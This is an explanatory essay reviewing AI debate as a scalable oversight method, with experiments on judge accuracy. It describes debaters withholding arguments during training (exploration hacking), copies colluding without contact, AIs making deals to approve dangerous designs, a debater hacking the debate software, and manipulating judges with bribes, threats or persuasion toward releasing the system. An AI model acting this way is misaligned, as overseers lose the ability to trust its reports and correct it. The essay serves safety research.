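They then trained the proof writer to assess its own work. The proof counted for 76% of the model's reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A worthless proof that the model correctly described as worthless could earn a reward of 0.24, while the same proof presented as perfect earned nothing. The finished model used the same weights to write and check proofs, and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When it failed to solve a problem fully, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

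Li and colleagues describe this as large-scale debate-like training, but the verifier was rewarded for agreeing with experts, not for beating the writer in front of a judge. The result is therefore strong evidence that one model can become good at both jobs, but much weaker evidence that rewarding it for winning debates would produce the same result. Kenton and colleagues offer some support for training the two roles together. In their preliminary runs, critics not trained alongside the solver were no more useful than no critic.

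### When measuring the gap requires known answers

A developer can measure the effect of speaking order without knowing the correct answers, by having two copies of a model debate many questions in both orders. Skill at finding faults is harder to measure. A critic that wins 30% of its debates could have caught every wrong answer when 30% were wrong, or only half of them when 60% were wrong. Only someone who knows which answers were wrong can distinguish these cases.

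Planted mistakes are a partial substitute. Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries and record the flaws they had put in. Readers who were given a model's criticisms found these flaws 50% more often than readers who were not. But a critic that is good at finding people's mistakes may be worse at finding those made by another copy of itself.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends that developers compare the critic with the judge on the intended kind of task before relying on debate. The paper's tasks had automatic tests or known solutions. Developers most need debate for tasks that have neither, so they would have to measure the gap between critic and judge on easier tasks and hope the result carries over.

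Shao and colleagues reduced their dependence on experts. In the last two rounds of training, they ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check any faults it reported. If no run found a genuine fault, they labelled the proof correct. These labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks. But if every run missed the same mistake, the flawed proof would enter the training data labelled correct, and the next verifier would learn to approve it. Mathematicians could still check for this, but people supervising a superhuman system might not be able to. They also could not tell from a low score whether a critic had failed to find a flaw or had deliberately not reported it.

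## The objection that a capable debater may choose not to expose the other

Suppose Bob has found the flaw in Alice's program and could explain it to the judge in one sentence. The equal-capability defense assumes that he will. Engels and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own debate experiments, which assume that both sides "faithfully engage in an adversarial debate". Even though Bob is rewarded for winning, the assumption can fail if he avoids his best arguments throughout training, or if he and Alice both gain from his silence.

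### Withholding arguments during training

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, define exploration hacking broadly as an agent strategically changing what it tries during training to influence the outcome. It works because reinforcement learning can't strengthen a counterargument that the model never makes. A debater that does this differs from a poorly trained critic because it could make the counterargument but chooses not to.

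If a model would mention a certain kind of backdoor only once in a million debates, there is about a 90% chance that it never mentions one during 100,000 debates of training. In that case, training can't reward the model for mentioning one.

In self-play, a debater that holds back faces a copy that also holds back, so it avoids the loss it should suffer against an opponent that didn't. Developers also can't detect the problem from the average score, which stays the same in a zero-sum game between copies whether or not the debaters are improving. When developers train a single model to solve problems, they may at least notice that its score has stopped rising.

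Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, gives a reason to doubt that models could hold back for long. Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and he expects this training to select aggressively against systems that don't do them. His reasoning is strong for skills that a debater needs in every debate, but weaker for an argument that wins only rarely, because the model loses little by withholding that argument and training has few chances to find it.

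Jang and colleagues trained models to hold back on certain tasks and found that the models could resist reinforcement learning on those tasks while still doing well on others. This shows that holding back can survive training, but not that models trained in the usual way hold back.

### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, writing for the UK AI Security Institute in May 2025, sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer would train the agent through debate and then defend four claims.

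1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could do much better with any other strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Exploration hacking threatens the first claim. If the debaters have stopped improving, they have probably reached a local equilibrium, where small changes of strategy don't help. Debaters might still do much better with a very different strategy, and a debater that withholds its best arguments could do so by using them. Buhl and colleagues therefore require "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. They admit that it is "mostly a hunch"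 that exploration hacking is the main obstacle at this point in the argument.

With this approach, the developer only has to find out whether a better-scoring strategy exists, and doesn't have to define scheming or work out the model's goals. If Bob is keeping quiet about a flaw, he could score better by pointing it out, so a guarantee that no better-scoring strategy exists would also be evidence that the debaters aren't cooperating. The guarantee would be much less useful with a poor judge, because debaters who explored more might just find better ways to mislead.

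The sketch lists six possible sources of such guarantees. One is to train Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If her score barely falls, that is some evidence that she was not playing a needlessly weak strategy. But her score could also stay the same because Bob is holding back too and continues to do so during the extra training. A large fall would also be ambiguous, since it might only mean that the original training stopped too early.

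Another approach is to have a trusted model make many attempts at an argument and keep the best, which gives a minimum for what the debater ought to achieve. This could reveal a debater that misses arguments a weaker model can find, but not one that withholds arguments only it can find, and those arguments matter most in a superhuman system. A developer could also train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.

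Two of the other proposals examine the model itself. One uses interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to estimate whether poor exploration caused training to settle where it did. The other looks for structure in the weights that would reveal training data with an unusually large effect on the reward. The last proposal is to study models that researchers deliberately built to hold back, as Jang and colleagues later did, and use the results to argue that the real system is unlikely to hold back.

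Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they did not know how to get robust exploration guarantees and called this "a major gap". They were optimistic about the research, but strongly expected it to need new techniques for looking inside models.

### Why debaters might cooperate

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that playing AI systems against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code. In his example, one AI designs nanotechnology and secretly wants to make as many staples as possible, while another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants. It commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it does better by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it.

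Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligences could not verify such a commitment, so his example applies only to far more capable systems. Buhl and colleagues assume a system that is only slightly superhuman. Much therefore depends on how long AI systems will be capable enough to help with safety research but not capable enough to make these deals. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about how useful AI will become before it is catastrophically dangerous. If Christiano is right, debate could be valuable even if it later became unreliable. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AI systems with conflicting goals would ally even without unusual forms of reasoning, in which case debaters could start colluding earlier.

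Proponents answer that under a zero-sum reward, no deal can benefit both debaters. Suppose that when both play their best, Alice wins 60% of debates and Bob wins 40%. Any deal that gives Bob more than 40% leaves Alice with less than the 60% she can win without it. Irving and colleagues add that this stays true if the debaters remember earlier debates, so they can't both gain by taking turns to win.

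Irving and colleagues also consider a case in which Alice hacks the debate software so that both sides win forever. The game would then no longer be zero-sum, but Bob could win the current debate by reporting the attempt. They are uneasy about relying on him to do so, because a system that is safe only because the debaters have been honest all along probably won't withstand a sudden, large betrayal.

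Small changes to the reward can also give the debaters a common interest. Kovařík (2020), in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, imagines a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater should point it out if a confused judge declares a draw, but may do better to stay silent if the rules penalise both sides for an inconclusive debate. For similar reasons, Kovařík objects to rewarding both debaters when both make good proposals, although either this reward or the penalty might improve a discussion between people.

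Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had models look for the crux of their disagreement together instead of defending fixed positions. Non-expert models judging the results were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for standard debate, which suggests that adversarial debate can leave some of the models' knowledge unused. But a method that works with models following instructions to find the truth may not work with models that have something to hide, which are the kind Kovařík warns about.

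### What the debaters want

The zero-sum argument concerns the debaters' rewards, but a trained model may want something other than its reward. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about a great deal, but both think that training a system to maximise a reward does not generally make it want that reward.

A reader of Kovařík's post gave an example in which the judge awards a win by pressing a button. One debater has learned to want a finger on the button, and the other to want no current to flow through it. During training these goals always conflict, so the debaters behave like opponents. But if someone unplugs the button and then presses it, both get what they want.

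A debater may also choose not to expose the other because their beliefs differ. In Kovařík's example, one person thinks a piece of food is chocolate and an enemy thinks it is poison, so both are happy for the first person to eat it. Kovařík had assumed that the debaters are copies of each other. He thinks this rules out most such cases, because copies start with the same goals and beliefs.

Copies may have other reasons to cooperate, however. If each copy wants to win its own debate, they are still opponents. But if the model has learned to want a particular outcome in the world, such as its developer never changing its values, both copies want the same thing, and Bob may gain nothing he cares about by exposing Alice. They need not exchange messages to cooperate, because Bob can expect a debater with his own weights to choose as he does. Buhl and colleagues similarly worry that separate runs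 of one system might coordinate without contact.

The easiest way to give debaters equal ability may therefore also give them the same interests. Letting them read each other's activations would not solve this, because it makes a lie easier to discover without giving Bob a reason to report it. A developer could instead train two models separately, but prover-estimator debate relies on each side knowing what the other knows, and separate training would weaken that.

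During training, though, the reward shapes Bob's behavior whatever he wants. If he exposes Alice even occasionally, he wins, and training makes him more likely to do it again. Their cooperation can last only if he almost never tries exposing her, which is exploration hacking again. It is unclear how often trained debaters would manage this. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on scheming and deception to future work.

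Debaters can also serve other aims without staying silent or lying. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can truthfully establish that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests its maintenance was neglected, even though nobody asked about maintenance. They propose letting the opponent challenge a slant that persists over many rounds. This limits the particular strategy they study but gives the judge more to check.

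### After training

Once training ends, the developer may not run debates at all, because Irving and colleagues' proposal allows the trained model's answers to be used without one. If the developer does run debates as a check but no longer updates the weights, neither winning nor staying silent affects Bob's future behaviour.

Good behaviour in training is also limited evidence about what a model will do later. Christiano expects that, above some level of ability, systems with a very wide range of motives would perform well in training because doing so preserves their influence over the world. A debater that performs well for this reason might expose every lie during training and stop afterwards.

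UK AISI, the institute behind the safety case, treats training and use separately in its summary. Debate first has to reward the right behaviour in training. Once the models are in use, the developer maintains that behaviour by submitting every answer and action to a debate and retraining the models at regular intervals.

This limits how often the system errs, but not which errors it makes. Suppose a single decision can do at most h harm, the developer retrains after every k decisions, and debate training allows an error rate of ε. Over T decisions, Buhl and colleagues suggest, the shortfall compared with an aligned system would be at most proportional to

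hk√T + hεT.

The first term reflects harm done before retraining takes effect, and the second reflects errors that debate never catches. Both are small only if h is small. If a single decision could cause a catastrophe, retraining would come too late, and even a very low error rate would offer little assurance.

Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict their case to a setting where sabotage requires many bad actions. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back an output such as a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre and uses the paper only if it passes several separate debates.

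Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them, or ten on average, are bad. Buhl and colleagues can't tell which errors the judge will miss, so they assume the worst about all of them. If it takes 50 coordinated bad actions to get a false paper through the checks, ten are probably too few. But five runs would together produce about 50, so the argument also needs the runs to be isolated from one another. Copies of the agent that could coordinate without contact would still undermine the argument.

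Buhl and colleagues concede that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in such forgiving settings. One idea for those systems is to generate many candidate actions and debate them before the system carries any out, which might lower the error rate further. The researchers say they are far from confident that this will work.

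## The objection that the judge can still be misled

Suppose Bob is exactly as capable as Alice, finds the flaw in her argument and explains it as well as anyone could. He still loses if the judge doesn't believe him. Equal capability describes only how the debaters compare, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge will believe the one who is right.

### True rebuttals that the judge does not believe

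Belief bias is the tendency to accept or reject an argument based on prior beliefs rather than its logic. Irving and colleagues worry about debates in which one debater, Alice, opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. A debate follows only one line of argument, and the rebuttal from her opponent, Bob, may rest on a premise that both debaters know is true but the judge rejects.

Judges may also struggle with the rule that a debater loses if one flaw is exposed. If Alice makes a moving point and a weaker one, and Bob shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

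The 2018 paper suggests that a developer could take a majority vote of several judges, give more weight to people who judge well, train judges, or avoid questions that people are known to judge badly. Instructions may also help, since people score higher on some science tests when they are asked what is known rather than what they believe. But debaters will also learn to influence the judge's biases, which helps the honest side only if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify.

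### An experiment on judges with false beliefs

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a judge who starts out wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

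The 507 human participants were not experts, and about half began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Those in the main debate condition chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. A comparison group had consultancy instead, in which an AI adviser with no opponent argued for one statement, which could be true or false.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy left it roughly where it was, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

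The gain is decent evidence that debate makes people doubt false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leads them to true ones. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after. If the debate had only made people doubt their beliefs and guess, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%, and 92 people who guess will get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The consultancy group started near 50%, so guessing would have barely changed its accuracy.

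Combining several participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting participants discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61% of verdicts after the debate were right, but the figure was 75% among people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A developer could train only on these confident verdicts, but would have to discard nearly three quarters of all verdicts.

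AI judges did worse, which matters because people don't have time to judge every debate in a training run. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold false beliefs, and debate corrected few of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20% correct, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13% to 8%. These figures may partly reflect how obedient the judges were, because their instructions were to answer from their assigned point of view but also to change their minds if they heard good enough reasons. The models' training data probably also included most of the facts, so judges without a false belief had little to learn from debate. No outside expert checked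 the statements.

### Concepts that the judge cannot follow

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to a single inference. Both accept that there is only one forgetful functor, that it has only one left adjoint, and that this left adjoint is the free functor from sets to groups. Bob concludes that the free functor is unique, which Alice denies. A judge who has no idea what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows, and rule for Bob. Alice can't move on to another line of the proof, because she has committed to where the first mistake is.

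This example may leave readers uneasy. A debater might slip in a step that looks logical but isn't, as the liar did in the iceberg debate by using one phrase in two senses. Much expert reasoning also can't be reduced to mechanical steps, and some of it may depend on methods the judge doesn't have. If the judge had never heard of probability, Bob would have to persuade the judge that statistical reasoning is sound before using a statistical argument.

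A debate may also be too long for the judge to hold in mind, even if they can understand any three consecutive statements out of 100. In theory, understanding each short stretch is enough, just as an amateur can check that each move in a Go game is legal and then count the score. But people who judge this way may make more mistakes in practice.

One reply is to let debaters admit ignorance, so that a debate too hard for the judge ends in "I don't know" rather than a wrong answer. A debater who claims ignorance has to defend the claim. Suppose the question is who wins a certain board game, and the debaters have time for only 100 moves. Alice says the game will take too long to settle. They play, with Alice trying to delay and Bob trying to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, Alice's claim was false. A developer would notice if debaters claimed ignorance so often that debate became useless,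 but might not notice if they did it too rarely.

Jiang and colleagues tried to take the burden off the judge with a collaborative alternative to debate. They used three sets of expert-level questions and kept 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In the debates, each model defended its answer for up to five turns, while in the collaborative version either model could adopt the other's answer. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

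| What the judge had to go on | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate cases, with no exchange between the advisers | 57.0% |
| A collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

When judges chose between two answers after a debate, they were only as accurate as random guessing. They did better when they read the two cases separately, so the arguing seems to have confused them. But the debaters were different models, and one in each pair was right about twice as often as the other, so this was not a test of equally capable debaters.

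The collaborative version worked largely because the judge deferred to the advisers. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of the 607 cases that Jiang and colleagues report. Always trusting the more accurate adviser in each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy, slightly more than the discussions achieved. A judge who accepts nearly everything the advisers agree on would also accept a lie they agreed on. Collaboration lost its advantage with stronger judges, who did about three percentage points better with debate.

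### Manipulating the judge

A very capable system might talk a person into something dangerous using text alone. Irving and colleagues reply that debaters' statements should be short. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough, so a debater, Alice, would need several, and after the first her opponent, Bob, could win by pointing out what she was doing. They also suggest that a developer might catch early attempts by noticing, for example, that the debater who speaks first has started to win every time. This would not help if the first successful attempt persuaded the judge to release the system.

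This reply works only if the judge can still listen to Bob. If a sentence could affect the judge the way malformed input crashes a program, Bob's warning would come too late.

The judge also can't stop reading Alice and rule for Bob whenever he accuses her of manipulation, because he would then accuse her in every debate. Someone in a forum discussion of the 2018 paper suggested that the judge stop reading but give the accuser only a 25% chance of winning. Bob would then rarely gain from a false accusation, but a real manipulator would still win 75% of the time when caught.

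A debater can also manipulate the judge by ordinary means. Kovařík and Carey (2019) point out in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that a debater could offer bribes or make threats, and that these work as long as the judge believes them, even if the debater couldn't carry them out. The judge could hold a second debate about whether the first one was fair, but that question may be harder than the original.

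Rules for the judge can block specific tricks. In a version of their experiment with no critic, Kenton and colleagues warned the judge that the solver might cite nonexistent results, and told it to reject any solution that relied on an advanced outside result without proving it. The rule removes an easy way to fool the judge, but it also makes the judge reject correct solutions that cite real theorems. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved debaters' mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge.

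### When the judge sees too little

A judge who has no false beliefs, understands everything and never falls for a trick can still reach the wrong answer if time runs out. Kovařík and Carey study this with "feature debates". In these debates, the world is a list of features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. The debaters know every feature and take turns revealing one at a time. They can't lie about a feature, but they choose which ones to reveal. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly as the debaters reveal features. Each debater's reward depends on how much closer its answer is to the judge's final estimate than its opponent's answer is.

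Suppose a machine is safe only if all four of its valves are closed. All four are closed, but the judge thinks each is equally likely to be open or closed. Alice argues that the machine is safe, and Bob argues that it isn't. Each is allowed to reveal the state of two valves.

| | Revealed | Judge's probability that the machine is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | 1/16 |
| Alice | Valve 1 is closed | 1/8 |
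| Bob | The colour of the casing | 1/8 |
| Alice | Valve 2 is closed | 1/4 |
| Bob | The serial number | 1/4 |

The judge ends up 75% sure that the machine is unsafe, even though both debaters played perfectly. Alice had only two turns, and Bob didn't mention any valves because that would have helped her. With four turns each, she could have shown all four valves and won. If the debaters could choose their answers freely, both would do best to say that the machine has a 25% chance of being safe, because that will be the judge's final estimate.

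Kovařík and Carey suggest that a debate is probably unreliable if the result depends heavily on who speaks first. The valve debate would pass this test, since it ends at 25% in either order.

But the judge in this model treats the revealed features as if someone had picked them at random. A shrewder judge would notice that Bob, who wanted to show that the machine was unsafe, spent his turns on the casing and the serial number. He would have mentioned any open valve, so his silence is strong evidence that all four are closed, provided that he knows their state and is trying to win. The judge can therefore make up for seeing very little by relying on Bob's ability and motives, which the earlier objections call into question.

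On other questions, the judge keeps changing sides. Suppose each of four parts has a 1% chance of being faulty, all four are in fact faulty, and the question is whether the number of faulty parts is odd. As the debaters reveal the faults one by one, the judge's probability for "odd" goes from 4% to 97%, 2%, 99% and finally 0%. A judge who stopped after the third fault would be almost certain of the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, since the debate isn't working if that opinion is still changing sharply at the end.

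A dishonest debater, Bob, can also stall by raising an unlikely problem, which forces Alice to spend a turn on the equally unlikely fact that solves it. In a worse version, each of his objections takes her several turns to answer.

Feature debates work much better when the evidence consists of independent points for and against, as in choosing a car. Each debater gives its strongest points first, so the judge can stop once the remaining points are too weak to change the result. But evidence is often not independent, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

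### Why a few bits can be enough

In feature debates, debaters can reveal only basic facts. If they can also make claims about intermediate results, the judge needs to see far less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this with the circuit argument, in which one debater writes down the value of every logic gate and the other points to an error.

Each of the four valves has the value 1 if it is closed and 0 if it is open. Gate A outputs 1 if valves 1 and 2 are both closed, gate B does the same for valves 3 and 4, and gate C outputs 1 if A and B both output 1. C's output is the answer, and 1 means safe.

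This time, Alice lies and says that the machine is unsafe, so she has to write 0 for C. If she writes 1 for both A and B, then C doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob points to C. If she writes 0 for A, Bob points to A. The judge looks at valves 1 and 2, sees that both are closed and rules against her. The same happens if she writes 0 for B.

The argument works for a circuit of any size. Alice can't change the inputs, because the judge can look at them. If every gate's value followed from its inputs, the last gate would give the true answer. A false answer therefore requires at least one wrong gate, and Bob can point to it. If Alice's answer is true, she can fill in every gate correctly, and Bob will have no error to point to. Checking the gate Bob points to takes log₂ m + 3 bits in a circuit of m gates.

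Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to everything that debate can efficiently decide by applying it to the judge's own reasoning. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out every step of the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict from the transcript, and Bob points to a wrong step. The number of steps is polynomial in the input length n, so the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n. The paper gives a figure of around 20 bits for an input of a million bits.

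The judge can't get by with many fewer bits than that. Each bit it reads can send it to one of two places next, so a judge who reads k bits has fewer than 2^k places it could ever look. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must be able to look at any of them, so k must be at least about log₂ n. Choosing at random what to read saves at most a few bits.

The proof assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake about what it checks. It also assumes everyone knows the judge's procedure gate by gate, which nobody does for a person or a language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters and opaque judges as open problems. Li and colleagues' lower bound shows that the number of checks can be far larger when the debaters can only query human judgement as a black box.

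Because the judge reads so little, each mistake counts for a lot. Suppose a judge reads 23 bits, the number for a circuit of a million gates, and gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance of reading them all correctly is only 79%. If the mistakes are random, repeating the check solves the problem. But suppose the judge is always wrong about one gate that can change the answer. Alice can put her only false value there, and when Bob points to that gate, the judge will see nothing wrong.

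### Errors that averaging does not remove

Random errors differ from one judge to the next, so they tend to cancel out. If each of 101 judges is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they share the same misconceptions and are all wrong about the same 40% of questions, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, and adding more such judges will only make the wrong verdicts look more secure.

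Training works in a similar way. An image classifier can learn to read digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as no single wrong label is as common as the right one. But it can't learn to read 4s correctly if most of them are labeled 9.

Carro and colleagues' AI juries had the same weakness. When a panel's judges were all copies of one model, increasing their number from three to seven did not significantly improve results. In seven-judge panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 16.5% of the time during discussion and wrong answers 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong answers 27.8% of the time, so discussion favoured correct answers.

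Debaters trained to win will seek out the questions that judges get wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that, in AI-written research, optimisation concentrates the remaining mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. A judge who is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions may therefore be wrong far more often in debates.

UK AISI's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a debate rule to limit the damage from human errors. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may overwrite the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive that many errors, wherever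 they were.

Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite 100 answers. If Alice's case depends on five of them, he can overwrite all five and win, even if she is right. He can't overturn a case that rests on 1,000 answers and needs only a majority of them. Alice therefore needs a lot of redundant evidence, much as she does in the protocols that require stable arguments. A commenter on the post worried that narrow questions would never have enough. If the question is whether one computer program ever stops, Bob can overwrite the answer to every relevant question, because those are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs.

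The rule also depends on which questions are counted. If the count covers the questions people normally face, the debaters may steer the debate towards strange ones that fall almost entirely within the 1% people get wrong. The developer could instead record and count the questions that trained debaters actually put to the judge, but has little reason to assume that people get 99% of those right.

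Measuring ε is difficult because many of the questions have no known answers, which is also why developers want debate. One reply in the comments was to compare the judges with larger teams of experts who take more time. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. That would find the most protection possible while the system still makes useful progress, which may not be enough.

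### Judges who come to trust the debaters

A judge can also undermine debate by following a sensible rule, such as voting for whichever answer seems more likely to be true. A forum critique of the 2018 proposal describes a judge who does this in a debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, when the judge can add only two numbers at a time.

Early in training, the debaters are unreliable. If Bob says the first half of the list adds up to 50 and the second half to 41, the judge has no reason to believe either figure, so Bob gains nothing by breaking the problem down. Late in training, the debaters are usually honest. Alice answers first and can choose the true sum, which leaves Bob with a false one, so the judge learns to believe Alice and discount Bob. Alice can then win by saying "92" and refusing to explain. If she starts to lie, the judge will go on believing her, so training no longer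 keeps her honest. Even if Bob catches her in a false statement, the judge may dismiss it as a slip that doesn't affect the answer.

Hiding from the judge who answered first would remove part of the problem, though the debaters might find ways to reveal it. A more thorough remedy is to change what the judge decides. In the rules that OpenAI's researchers used in 2019, if the debaters disagreed about a subclaim, the judge ruled on that subclaim instead of the original question. Alice's general reputation then counts for much less, because the judge is deciding something small enough to check. If she refuses to justify her answer and Bob justifies his, he wins unless she successfully challenges his justification.

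The judge has to stick to these rules even when they feel wrong, for example by ruling against a debater who is probably right about the main question but has lost on a detail. When neither debater challenges the other, the judge should assume that each could have defended its statements in the time remaining, but how strongly that ability indicates that the statements are true is an open research question.

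## Does the honest side win when both debaters are the same model?

Researchers can test the equal-capability defense fairly directly by having one copy of a model argue for the right answer and another copy argue for a wrong one. The judge's accuracy then equals the honest side's win rate, and a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

Most of these experiments use free-form debate, in which each side says what it likes within a word limit and no rule requires them to narrow the dispute to a single subclaim. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this format. In most of the experiments below, the honest side won more than half of the debates. Its margin depended largely on what the judge lacked and on whether a debater could supply it.

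### Matched debaters with no hidden text

In an October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, the honest side persuaded 57.6% of the human judges. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, were closely matched. They argued simultaneously, and the researchers swapped the order of the arguments so that neither side gained from its position on the page. The debaters knew more about the subject than the judges did, but neither had a source text that the judges couldn't see.

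The researchers also checked whether a debate improved people's answers to a related question, beyond the claim being debated. For example, some participants read a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then were asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Across all topics, accuracy on the related question rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Those figures are consistent with 45 of 89 people being right before the debate and 52 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

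In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two AI advisers argued opposite sides of claims about COVID-19 to judges who already had views on the pandemic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, where a single adviser argued one side, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. A lone adviser that agreed with a judge's initial belief often strengthened it, whether or not it was true, and judges often resisted one that disagreed.

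Debaters arguing for the wrong answer against an equally capable opponent still won 30% of the time in one experiment and 42% in the other. Those rates are high if lying is harder than telling the truth. But the judges could not check much of what they read. If Alice says that a market for supersonic flights existed in the 1970s and Bob says that it didn't, a reader who has never heard of Concorde can only judge whose story is more consistent. These experiments mostly test whether an honest debater can convince the judge, and are weaker tests of whether it can find the flaw in its opponent's argument.

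### Stories that the judge could not read

In earlier experiments, the honest debater had much more persuasive evidence to show. Most of these experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories several thousand words long.

In the first experiments, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people write short arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about a story. They showed these arguments, with excerpts from the story, to judges who didn't have time to read it all. The arguments did not make the judges significantly more accurate, and neither did a second round of counterarguments.

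Michael and colleagues got a much better result a year later in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They recruited experienced human debaters, allowed longer exchanges, and showed the judge only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. The honest side won 84% of the debates, whereas judges were right 74% of the time with consultancy.

Their analysis of the mistakes is more useful than the win rate for the question of equal capability. They attributed 46% of the errors in debate to mistakes by the honest debater, who might have overlooked the best quotation, for example, and 52% of the errors in consultancy to the adviser hiding the relevant evidence. More skilled debaters should make fewer such mistakes, while a more skilled adviser should hide evidence better. This is some reason to expect debate to improve, and consultancy to get worse, as the debaters and the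 adviser become more capable.

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Only the debaters could read the story. The honest side won 76% of the time with a model as judge and 88% with a person. Without any help, model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%.

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive without training them, by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) instead trained a small language model to win QuALITY debates against copies of itself, with a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. This training made the judge about four percentage points more accurate. Training a lone consultant to be persuasive produced no such gain, so having an opponent seems to have mattered.

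### A gap in information and a gap in reasoning

A quotation can settle a dispute about a story. Suppose the question is whether Tom has visited a space station before. Bob says he hasn't. Alice quotes a line in which Tom remembers eating in the station's canteen every day for a year, and the software confirms that the line is in the text. Once the judge has read that line, they need no special ability to see that Alice is right.

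Suppose the judge has a complete mathematical proof and must decide whether it is valid. Bob says it is. Alice says line 40 does not follow from line 39. The judge can read both lines and has nothing left to look up, but may still not know who is right.

The liar in these experiments can choose misleading quotations but can't forge them, as with the pixels in the 2018 digit game. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that hiding a text from the judge doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning. A person judging a superhuman system would also be worse than it at reasoning and persuasion, and the honest debater can't correct for that with a quotation. Jiang and colleagues similarly object that people find it easier to spot a logical inconsistency than to make up for a complete lack of expertise.

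Hiding the text from the judge still models some real tasks fairly well. A busy lawyer is in the same position as a QuALITY judge if Alice can point to the one clause in a long contract that contradicts Bob.

It is a poor model of others. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) gave the example of an AI system that writes a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. Raters who don't understand the science can't give useful feedback on the report, even when they can read all of it.

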